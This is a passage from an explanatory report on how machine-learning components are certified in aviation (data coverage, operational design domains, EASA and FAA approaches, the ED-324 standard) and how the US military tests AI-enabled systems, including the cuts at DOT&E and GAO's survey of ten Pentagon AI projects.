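| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 possibilities | 9 | 1 |
| **Combinations** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

They then removed two groups of combinations that they considered harmless. In one, the aircraft are too far apart in height to meet in the time left. A near mid-air collision requires a height difference of less than 100 feet, and the intruder flies level, so with *τ* seconds left the difference can be at most

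100 + (3,200/60) × *τ* feet.

With ten seconds left, that is 633 feet. In the other group, the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Removing both left 76,416 combinations.

Their earlier simulations had produced 1.97 million data points, but these fell into only 2,001 (2.6%) of the remaining combinations, leaving 74,415 with no data. The low figure is unsurprising because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The program lists the empty combinations so engineers can simulate them next, which should not take long for a system this small.

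The method probably discards some safety-relevant combinations, although Stefani and colleagues say it discards none. Most of the savings, a factor of 288, come from reducing two variables to a single bin each, and both affect safety. The intruder is always level, so the tests leave out the climbing and descending intruders that caused trouble in the ACAS X stress tests. VerticalCAS also has a separate network for each previous advisory, so a combination can count as covered when only one of the nine networks has been tested on it.

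Removing aircraft that are moving apart is also risky. Bak and Tran found a collision in which the own aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path and the ACAS Xu networks turned it back. A vertical system could make the same kind of mistake, and this coverage measure would not require anyone to look for it.

A combination counts as covered after a single test, even if the network gave the wrong advice. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this and call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

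### Can named parameters describe a picture?

VerticalCAS takes only a few numbers as input, and the ODD lists all of them. A runway camera is a much harder case. Its ODD might name a dozen conditions, such as sun height, visibility, rain, distance and approach angle. Dividing each condition into ten bins gives a trillion combinations.

Even a full set would not cover everything the camera might see, because two pictures can match on all 12 conditions and still look very different. On the Florida flights, Daedalean's system mistook a river with two bridges for a runway. An engineer could have filled every bin for light, weather and distance without including such a river, and probably nobody would have thought to make bridges that look like runway ends a condition.

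Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts also struggle to specify how conditions depend on one another, especially where weather is involved. They derive the ODD from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition *i* gives a new condition a score *a*ᵢ, which is 1 if the two are identical and falls toward 0 as they become less alike. The scores combine as

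*a* = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)(1 − *a*₃)…

If only two records are close enough to matter, with scores of 0.5 and 0.4, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The new condition is inside the ODD if the combined score reaches a set threshold.

This captures combinations that an expert might miss, such as fog being more common at low temperatures. But it is still limited to quantities that someone chose to record, so it would not help with the bridges. It also describes where there is data, which is not the same as where the model works or where an airline wants to fly.

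Named parameters are good for showing that a test set lacks a known condition, such as night or snow, but they cannot show that the set is complete. Testing at airports the network has never seen, as *LARD 2.0* did, is a useful addition because it introduces differences that the named parameters don't cover.

### The search for workable methods

According to EASA, its research project on Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) aimed to find concrete ways to comply with the main objectives for learning. The project examined generalization, robustness, and the completeness and representativeness of data. The *MLEAP Final Report* relates this work to the steps of the W-shaped process.

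Later work suggests that the project did not settle how an applicant should prove completeness. In 2026, Stefani and colleagues still described the procedure as undetermined. They note that in an earlier project, EASA and Collins Aerospace checked coverage by dividing the ODD into categories and looking at a chart of how many examples fell into each. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes its own way to define an ODD because EASA gives developers no further guidance on it.

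### Monitoring in service

EASA expects companies to keep monitoring a model after approval and to explain how they would detect falling performance, changes in the data, misuse, cyberattacks and unexpected behavior. The aircraft also has to record data for this monitoring and for accident investigations.

Flights in service can produce far more evidence than testing. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each land five times a day makes 182,500 landings a year. If a detector misses the runway once in 10,000 landings, the fleet will experience about 18 misses in the first year. The company will notice them only if it can compare the detector's output with another source, such as satellite positions. Monitoring finds these failures only after they have happened on real flights, so it can't replace testing for functions where one failure may be catastrophic.

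If a company retrains the model in response, it must verify the new weights. Even if it only moves the old weights to a different computer, it must analyze which evidence still holds.

### ED-324: a standard that keeps slipping

ED-324, known in the United States as ARP6983, is the machine-learning counterpart of DO-178C. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, formed in 2019, is writing it. The published version should give companies one process that both the European and American regulators could accept.

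In mid-2025, EUROCAE aimed to publish the standard by the end of that year. By August, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and had moved the date to June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. Worked examples and other supporting reports should follow in mid-2027.

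The first edition will cover models that learn offline from labeled examples, in aircraft and in air traffic control, up to level C. The committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. The edition leaves out cybersecurity and human factors. Reinforcement learning is deferred to a later edition, although EASA's latest concept paper already discusses it.

EASA worried that the standard would come too late to support its rulemaking, and the standard was not ready in time for the first proposal. The FAA has a more basic objection, that the draft pays too much attention to how developers build a model and too little to the finished product. The committee replies that its approach is based on performance, since safety in machine learning means keeping error within set limits.

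### The FAA's approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles rather than detailed rules. It recommends that developers use existing procedures wherever these work, begin with less critical functions, and gain experience in lower-risk settings such as drones and cargo flights. Initial approvals will cover only models whose weights stay fixed in service ("learned" models), not those that continue to change ("learning" models).

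Where existing procedures do not work, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method in an *issue paper*. In the best-documented case, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company submitted a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper on how such evidence could show compliance.

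This is a sensible but easy first case. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation, so engineers can presumably work out the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's output. A network that finds the runway in a photograph is harder to check because no formula gives the right answer.

The FAA wants applicants to set requirements and supply evidence for the finished model's precision, behavior inside and outside the operational design domain (ODD), expected error, confidence in its outputs, and sensitivity to changes in the input, and for the completeness of the data. EASA asks for much of the same evidence, but also sets objectives for each step of development.

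| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | General requirements, then each area of aviation | Individual projects, then standards |
| Emphasis | The learning process and the resulting model | The finished model |
| Where it starts | Below levels A and B | Low-criticality functions, such as level D |
| Route for early projects | Special conditions | Issue papers |

The FAA's emphasis on testing the finished model seems better suited to learned components, because a well-documented process can still produce a network that fails at night. But those tests depend on the test data, and checking where the data came from means looking at the process, so an applicant would need both test results and evidence about the process.

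If the regulators' demands diverge, manufacturers may have to certify each system twice, which Bezzecchi and colleagues fear could make some systems too expensive to build. The regulators have shown signs of cooperating. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the FAA was in the group that helped develop EASA's proposal. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the two agencies said their leaders would regularly review joint work on certification and flight deck automation.

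### Too strict, or impossible to satisfy?

Critics can argue that the European limits keep out systems that would save lives. The ban on levels A and B applies even when both pilots are unconscious and the alternative to an imperfect automatic landing may be a crash. EASA also refuses to lower the level of a learned component merely because it is a small part of a larger system. Requiring complete coverage gives a combination that occurs once in a century the same weight as one that occurs every day. Stefani and colleagues suggest skipping very unlikely combinations, if the regulator agrees.

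The opposite criticism is that the rules require evidence nobody knows how to produce. No test set is nearly large enough to verify the strictest failure-rate target, and no method is accepted for showing that images cover an ODD. An applicant could complete every step of the W, fill every bin and still not know how often the system fails. Littlewood and Strigini criticized conventional software standards on much the same grounds, but aircraft with software developed to those standards have flown safely for decades.

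How serious this is depends on the level. For levels C and D, a modest fleet can fly enough failure-free hours to support the permitted failure rate, so the rules for these levels need not rest on coverage arguments alone. For levels A and B, the evidence is missing, and EASA is right not to accept a network whose failure alone could cause a catastrophe.

The case for an exception is strongest where a trusted backup can take over, as on the X-62A. The backup would then have to meet the strict standard, and the network could meet a lower one. For an aircraft that must land while its pilots are unconscious, someone would still have to build a backup that can land it.

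## US defense testing: the rules for AI-enabled systems and how far they are followed

The US military tests and approves its own weapons, so no outside regulator checks a machine-learning component before troops use it. The Pentagon issued its first detailed rules for testing AI-enabled systems in December 2024. Since then, it has cut back the office that oversees the most realistic tests and pushed to get AI to troops faster.

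### Two kinds of testing

*Developmental testing* checks whether a system meets its specification, which is close to verification. *Operational testing* is close to validation, because it checks whether the system works for real users in realistic conditions.

Suppose a drone carries software that finds missile launchers, and the specification requires it to detect 90% of them in clear daylight from 10,000 feet. Developmental testers fly the drone over launchers in those conditions and count the detections. Operational testers give the drone to an ordinary crew, add dust, decoys and a poor radio link, and see whether the crew finds the launchers in time. The software could pass the first test but fail the second if it raises so many false alarms that the crew switches it off.

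The military services have their own agencies for operational testing. In 1983, Congress added a central office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to assess new weapons independently. Congress did so after the failure of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO.

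### Which documents bind

Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, explain that Pentagon instructions and manuals set out what programs must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it. The main documents are these:

| Document | Date | Does it bind programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI tenets | May 2021 | No, they are in a memo |
| Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | 2023 | Yes, unless the Pentagon waives it |
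| Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI | December 2024 | Yes |
| Guidebook for AI-enabled systems | February 2025 | No |
| Guidebook for autonomous systems | September 2025 | No |

(*Live-fire testing* covers how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do.)

These rules still appear to be in force. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry is from April 2026, lists no replacement for the AI guidebook or for the instruction the manual is based on. But the Pentagon told Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that it planned to revise its test policies by the end of 2026.

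*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) concentrates on models that learn from labeled examples and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore not cover the agents that flew the X-62A or chatbots that help staff write plans. Jordan and Sparrow said that a second edition of the AI guidebook would cover both types of AI, but the guidebook's guidance is not binding.

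### What the manual requires

In the manual, the Department of Defense distinguishes four sets of data, using "validation" in the machine-learning sense:

| Data | Purpose | Do developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Tuning the model | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the trained model | Yes, they share it with the testers |
| Independent test | Measuring performance in realistic conditions, including unfamiliar and faulty inputs | No |

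The independent set is the most valuable. The shared test set may come from the same source as the training data, so a network that recognizes tanks by the grass around them could pass on it. That network should fail on the independent set if testers collect it at a new location. The independent set has to represent real operations and grow over time. The manual lets testers use synthetic data, but that data is only as good as the simulator that produced it.

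Testers must gather evidence across all the conditions in which the military plans to use the system and look for conditions that could push it outside its expected limits. If engineers compress a model to fit a smaller computer, testers must consider the effects of compression.

The requirements for testing how people use the system are unusually detailed. Testers examine workload, the quality of the instructions, and how well users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for. They also check whether users notice unexpected behavior and react in time. An operator with the Air Force's overconfident target recognizer would probably have failed this check, because the recognizer's confidence scores gave no warning.

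Each program must decide in advance which changes will trigger new tests, such as a new sensor or a change in the incoming data. Its test plan must state how often developers retrain the model and whether they do so during testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) reprints additional rules for autonomous weapons from Directive 3000.09. After the first operational test of these weapons, any further change requires tests showing that critical safety features still work. Someone must also watch for changes in the surroundings that call for retesting.

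The manual does not set a minimum accuracy or number of trials, so each program defines how much testing is adequate. This flexibility makes sense because the same rules apply to both spare-parts software and missiles, but it also lets a program choose an easy test unless an outside reviewer objects.

A program office may also have trouble finding the rules. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) followed an imaginary AI program through the planning steps of the Pentagon's process for buying software. The core documents gave weak or no direction on training data, retraining triggers and falling performance, and supplementary documents filled only some of the gaps. The rules are more complete than the study suggests, because its list of principal documents omits Manual 5000.101, which addresses all three subjects. But a program manager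 might also miss a manual that two specialists at Purdue University left off their list.

### Failures between the test points

Engineers usually test a weapon under selected conditions and estimate its performance in between. If the launcher-finding software detected 95% of launchers from 8,000 feet and 93% from 12,000, an engineer would expect about 94% from 10,000 feet. This kind of estimate is often reasonable for a radar or an engine, and engineers can use physics to tell where to be careful, such as near the speed of sound, where aircraft behave differently.

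The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that learned models usually lack a theory that predicts how they will perform between test points. A small change in the input can greatly change the output, and poor results can occur anywhere in the tested range, not only at its edges. For example, detection software might find only 40% of launchers from 10,000 feet, and tests at 8,000 and 12,000 feet would not reveal this.

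The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Ordinary test points can establish the average. To find the worst case, testers search for failures, using each result to choose the next test, much as adaptive stress testing did for ACAS X. The automated search needs a simulator that the Pentagon has accepted as realistic enough. For some models, mathematical proofs can also establish an upper limit on the error.

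### The cuts at the test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies them by saying that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" kept the military from fielding the best systems quickly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that the office was to cut its staff from about 94 to 46 and lose most of its 100 to 200 contractors, and that Hegseth expected to save about $300 million a year.

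The office had 173 programs on its oversight list that May. It then removed 90, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), which cites GAO. Some had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. If it added none, it had about 1.8 programs per staff member both before and after the cuts. This ratio excludes contractors, and GAO reports that the officers who assess individual programs were assigned more of them.

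The services can still run operational tests on their programs that leave the list, but those programs lose the outside review, which matters most where a program sets its own standard for adequate testing. The directive on autonomous weapons also relies on DOT&E to decide when a changed system needs certain new tests.

*Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) quotes GAO's concern about "undocumented shortfalls" in the weapons that troops receive. But DOT&E's acting head wrote in the office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it had continued "to ensure adequate testing". Outsiders will find it harder to check such claims in future because the Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, August 2026).

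### The 2026 strategy and a framework due in 2027

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy called for an "AI-first" military and stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, reports that the strategy also set new timelines for development and directed the department to use models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military uses.

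Congress's annual defense law for fiscal 2026 requires a Pentagon team, by June 2027, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. The Pentagon then has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Congress left it to the Pentagon to decide how well a model must perform.

A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in research or testing don't count. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. The threshold would exclude a target recognizer with 200 operators but include an office assistant with 100,000 users. The same law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives the directive on autonomous weapons.

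### Ten officials and ten projects

GAO's October report is one of the few sources on how individual projects follow the Pentagon's guidelines. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and surveillance tools. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, so the answers don't reflect any changes made by the January 2026 strategy.

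| Answer | Officials out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Requirements not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

The survey can show that these gaps exist in some projects, but not how common they are among the 378 AI projects the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. The ten projects surveyed were not a random sample, and GAO warns against generalizing from them. Even in a random sample, three answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%.

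The first answer may be good news, since testing is supposed to find risks. The four officials who had identified none may have had safe projects or may not have looked yet. The second answer does not show that anyone broke a binding rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

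The third answer is the most worrying because Manual 5000.101 requires a monitoring plan as part of the test strategy. Once a project covered by the manual has that strategy, someone should know the answer. Czyz said some projects were at an early stage, which may explain the uncertainty. Most of the ten had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets.

GAO also found that the council that coordinates Responsible AI work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that only three of ten authorized Responsible AI positions were filled as of February 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force respondent said that contractors' proprietary models gave too little insight into their data and algorithms. Under the manual, testers should help secure access to both through contracts, which is much easier before the military signs them.

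GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations by email, but GAO told NPR that the department had carried out neither by October 22. The Pentagon did not respond when NPR asked for a timeline. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization.

### When the enemy adapts

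Even a well-run operational test can become a poor guide to a system's performance once an enemy learns how the system works. Weather and terrain may also differ from test conditions, but an enemy looks for the model's weaknesses.

Suppose testers try the launcher-finding software on launchers disguised in the proportions they expect to meet:

| Disguise | Share of launchers | Missed by the software |
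|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% |
| Ordinary net | 8% | 20% |
| Net with a certain pattern | 2% | 90% |

The overall miss rate is the average of the last column, weighted by the shares:

0.90 × 5% + 0.08 × 20% + 0.02 × 90% = 7.9%.

If the enemy notices that launchers under patterned nets survive, it can put such nets on all its launchers, and the software will miss 90% of them. The test result was correct for the original mix of disguises, but using the software gives the enemy a reason to change the mix.

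Testers can look for such weaknesses by acting as the enemy, which engineers call *red-teaming*. Suppose a red team tries 100 disguises chosen at random and none works. By the 3/*n* rule, at most about 3% of all such disguises work. That limit might be reassuring if the threat were random, like weather, but an enemy can search for the disguise that works best and use it every time. If the true share is 1%, the red team had a 37% chance of finding nothing, while an enemy who tries 1,000 disguises will find about ten that work. This search will take a long time if the enemy has to learn from which launchers survive, but an enemy who steals a copy of the model can do it on a computer overnight.

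The manual therefore requires live-fire tests to include attempts to deceive the model, to learn about it by querying it, and to tamper with the data that developers use to train or test it (*data poisoning*).

The other defense is to retrain the model faster than the enemy adapts. If an enemy needs *a* months to find a new trick, and developers then need *r* months to retrain, retest and distribute the model, it works as intended for a share of the time equal to

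*a* / (*a* + *r*).

If *a* is three months, the share is 33% when an update takes six months and 75% when it takes one month. Under Directive 3000.09, testers should confirm that developers can quickly reprogram an autonomous weapon with new data. Each update still needs a test, because retraining against patterned nets might make the software mistake trucks for launchers. The manual therefore calls for automating tests as far as possible and for ways to return to an earlier version if the new one malfunctions.

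### Does testing cost lives or save them?

The case for speed is strongest where troops are already in danger. If a system for spotting attack drones works, soldiers go without it for as long as testing lasts. Hegseth applies this reasoning to competition with other countries. In a January speech quoted by NPR, he called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and described the Pentagon's cycles of months and years as unacceptable. Early fielding also exposes a system to conditions that no test range can reproduce.

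Critics reply that a faulty weapon can kill the troops it is supposed to protect, as the M16's malfunctions did. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the cuts at DOT&E "will cost service members' lives" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). A faulty system may also be worse than none. For example, soldiers who trust a faulty drone detector may stop watching the sky.

Which side is right about a given system depends partly on how soon someone would notice a flaw. As an invented example, suppose six months of testing would reliably show whether a drone detector has a serious flaw, and there is a 20% chance that it does. A good detector saves two lives a month, and a flawed one leads to ten extra deaths a month until someone notices and withdraws it. Compared with waiting, fielding it now saves 0.8 × 2 × 6 = 9.6 lives on average over the six months. If the flaw takes *m* months to notice, fielding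 now also leads to 0.2 × 10 × *m* = 2*m* extra deaths on average. Fielding now is therefore better only if users would notice the flaw within 4.8 months. The argument for speed depends on monitoring, which three of the ten officials could not confirm for their projects.

Better testing might also be faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), which covers all weapons and not only those that use AI, compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies. Those companies involve testers from the start, test repeatedly during development, use detailed digital models of the product, and keep asking users for feedback. GAO found that Pentagon policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. Weapons programs had told GAO that problems discovered in testing contributed to delays. Finding those problems earlier should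 make them cheaper and quicker to fix.

The Pentagon and the services agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the other one, which would have made test plans include agreements on how programs will get continuing feedback from users. It plans instead to recommend that program managers invite fleet representatives to join their test planning groups. User feedback matters for machine-learning components because sailors may be the first to see one fail in new conditions and learn that the old test results no longer apply.
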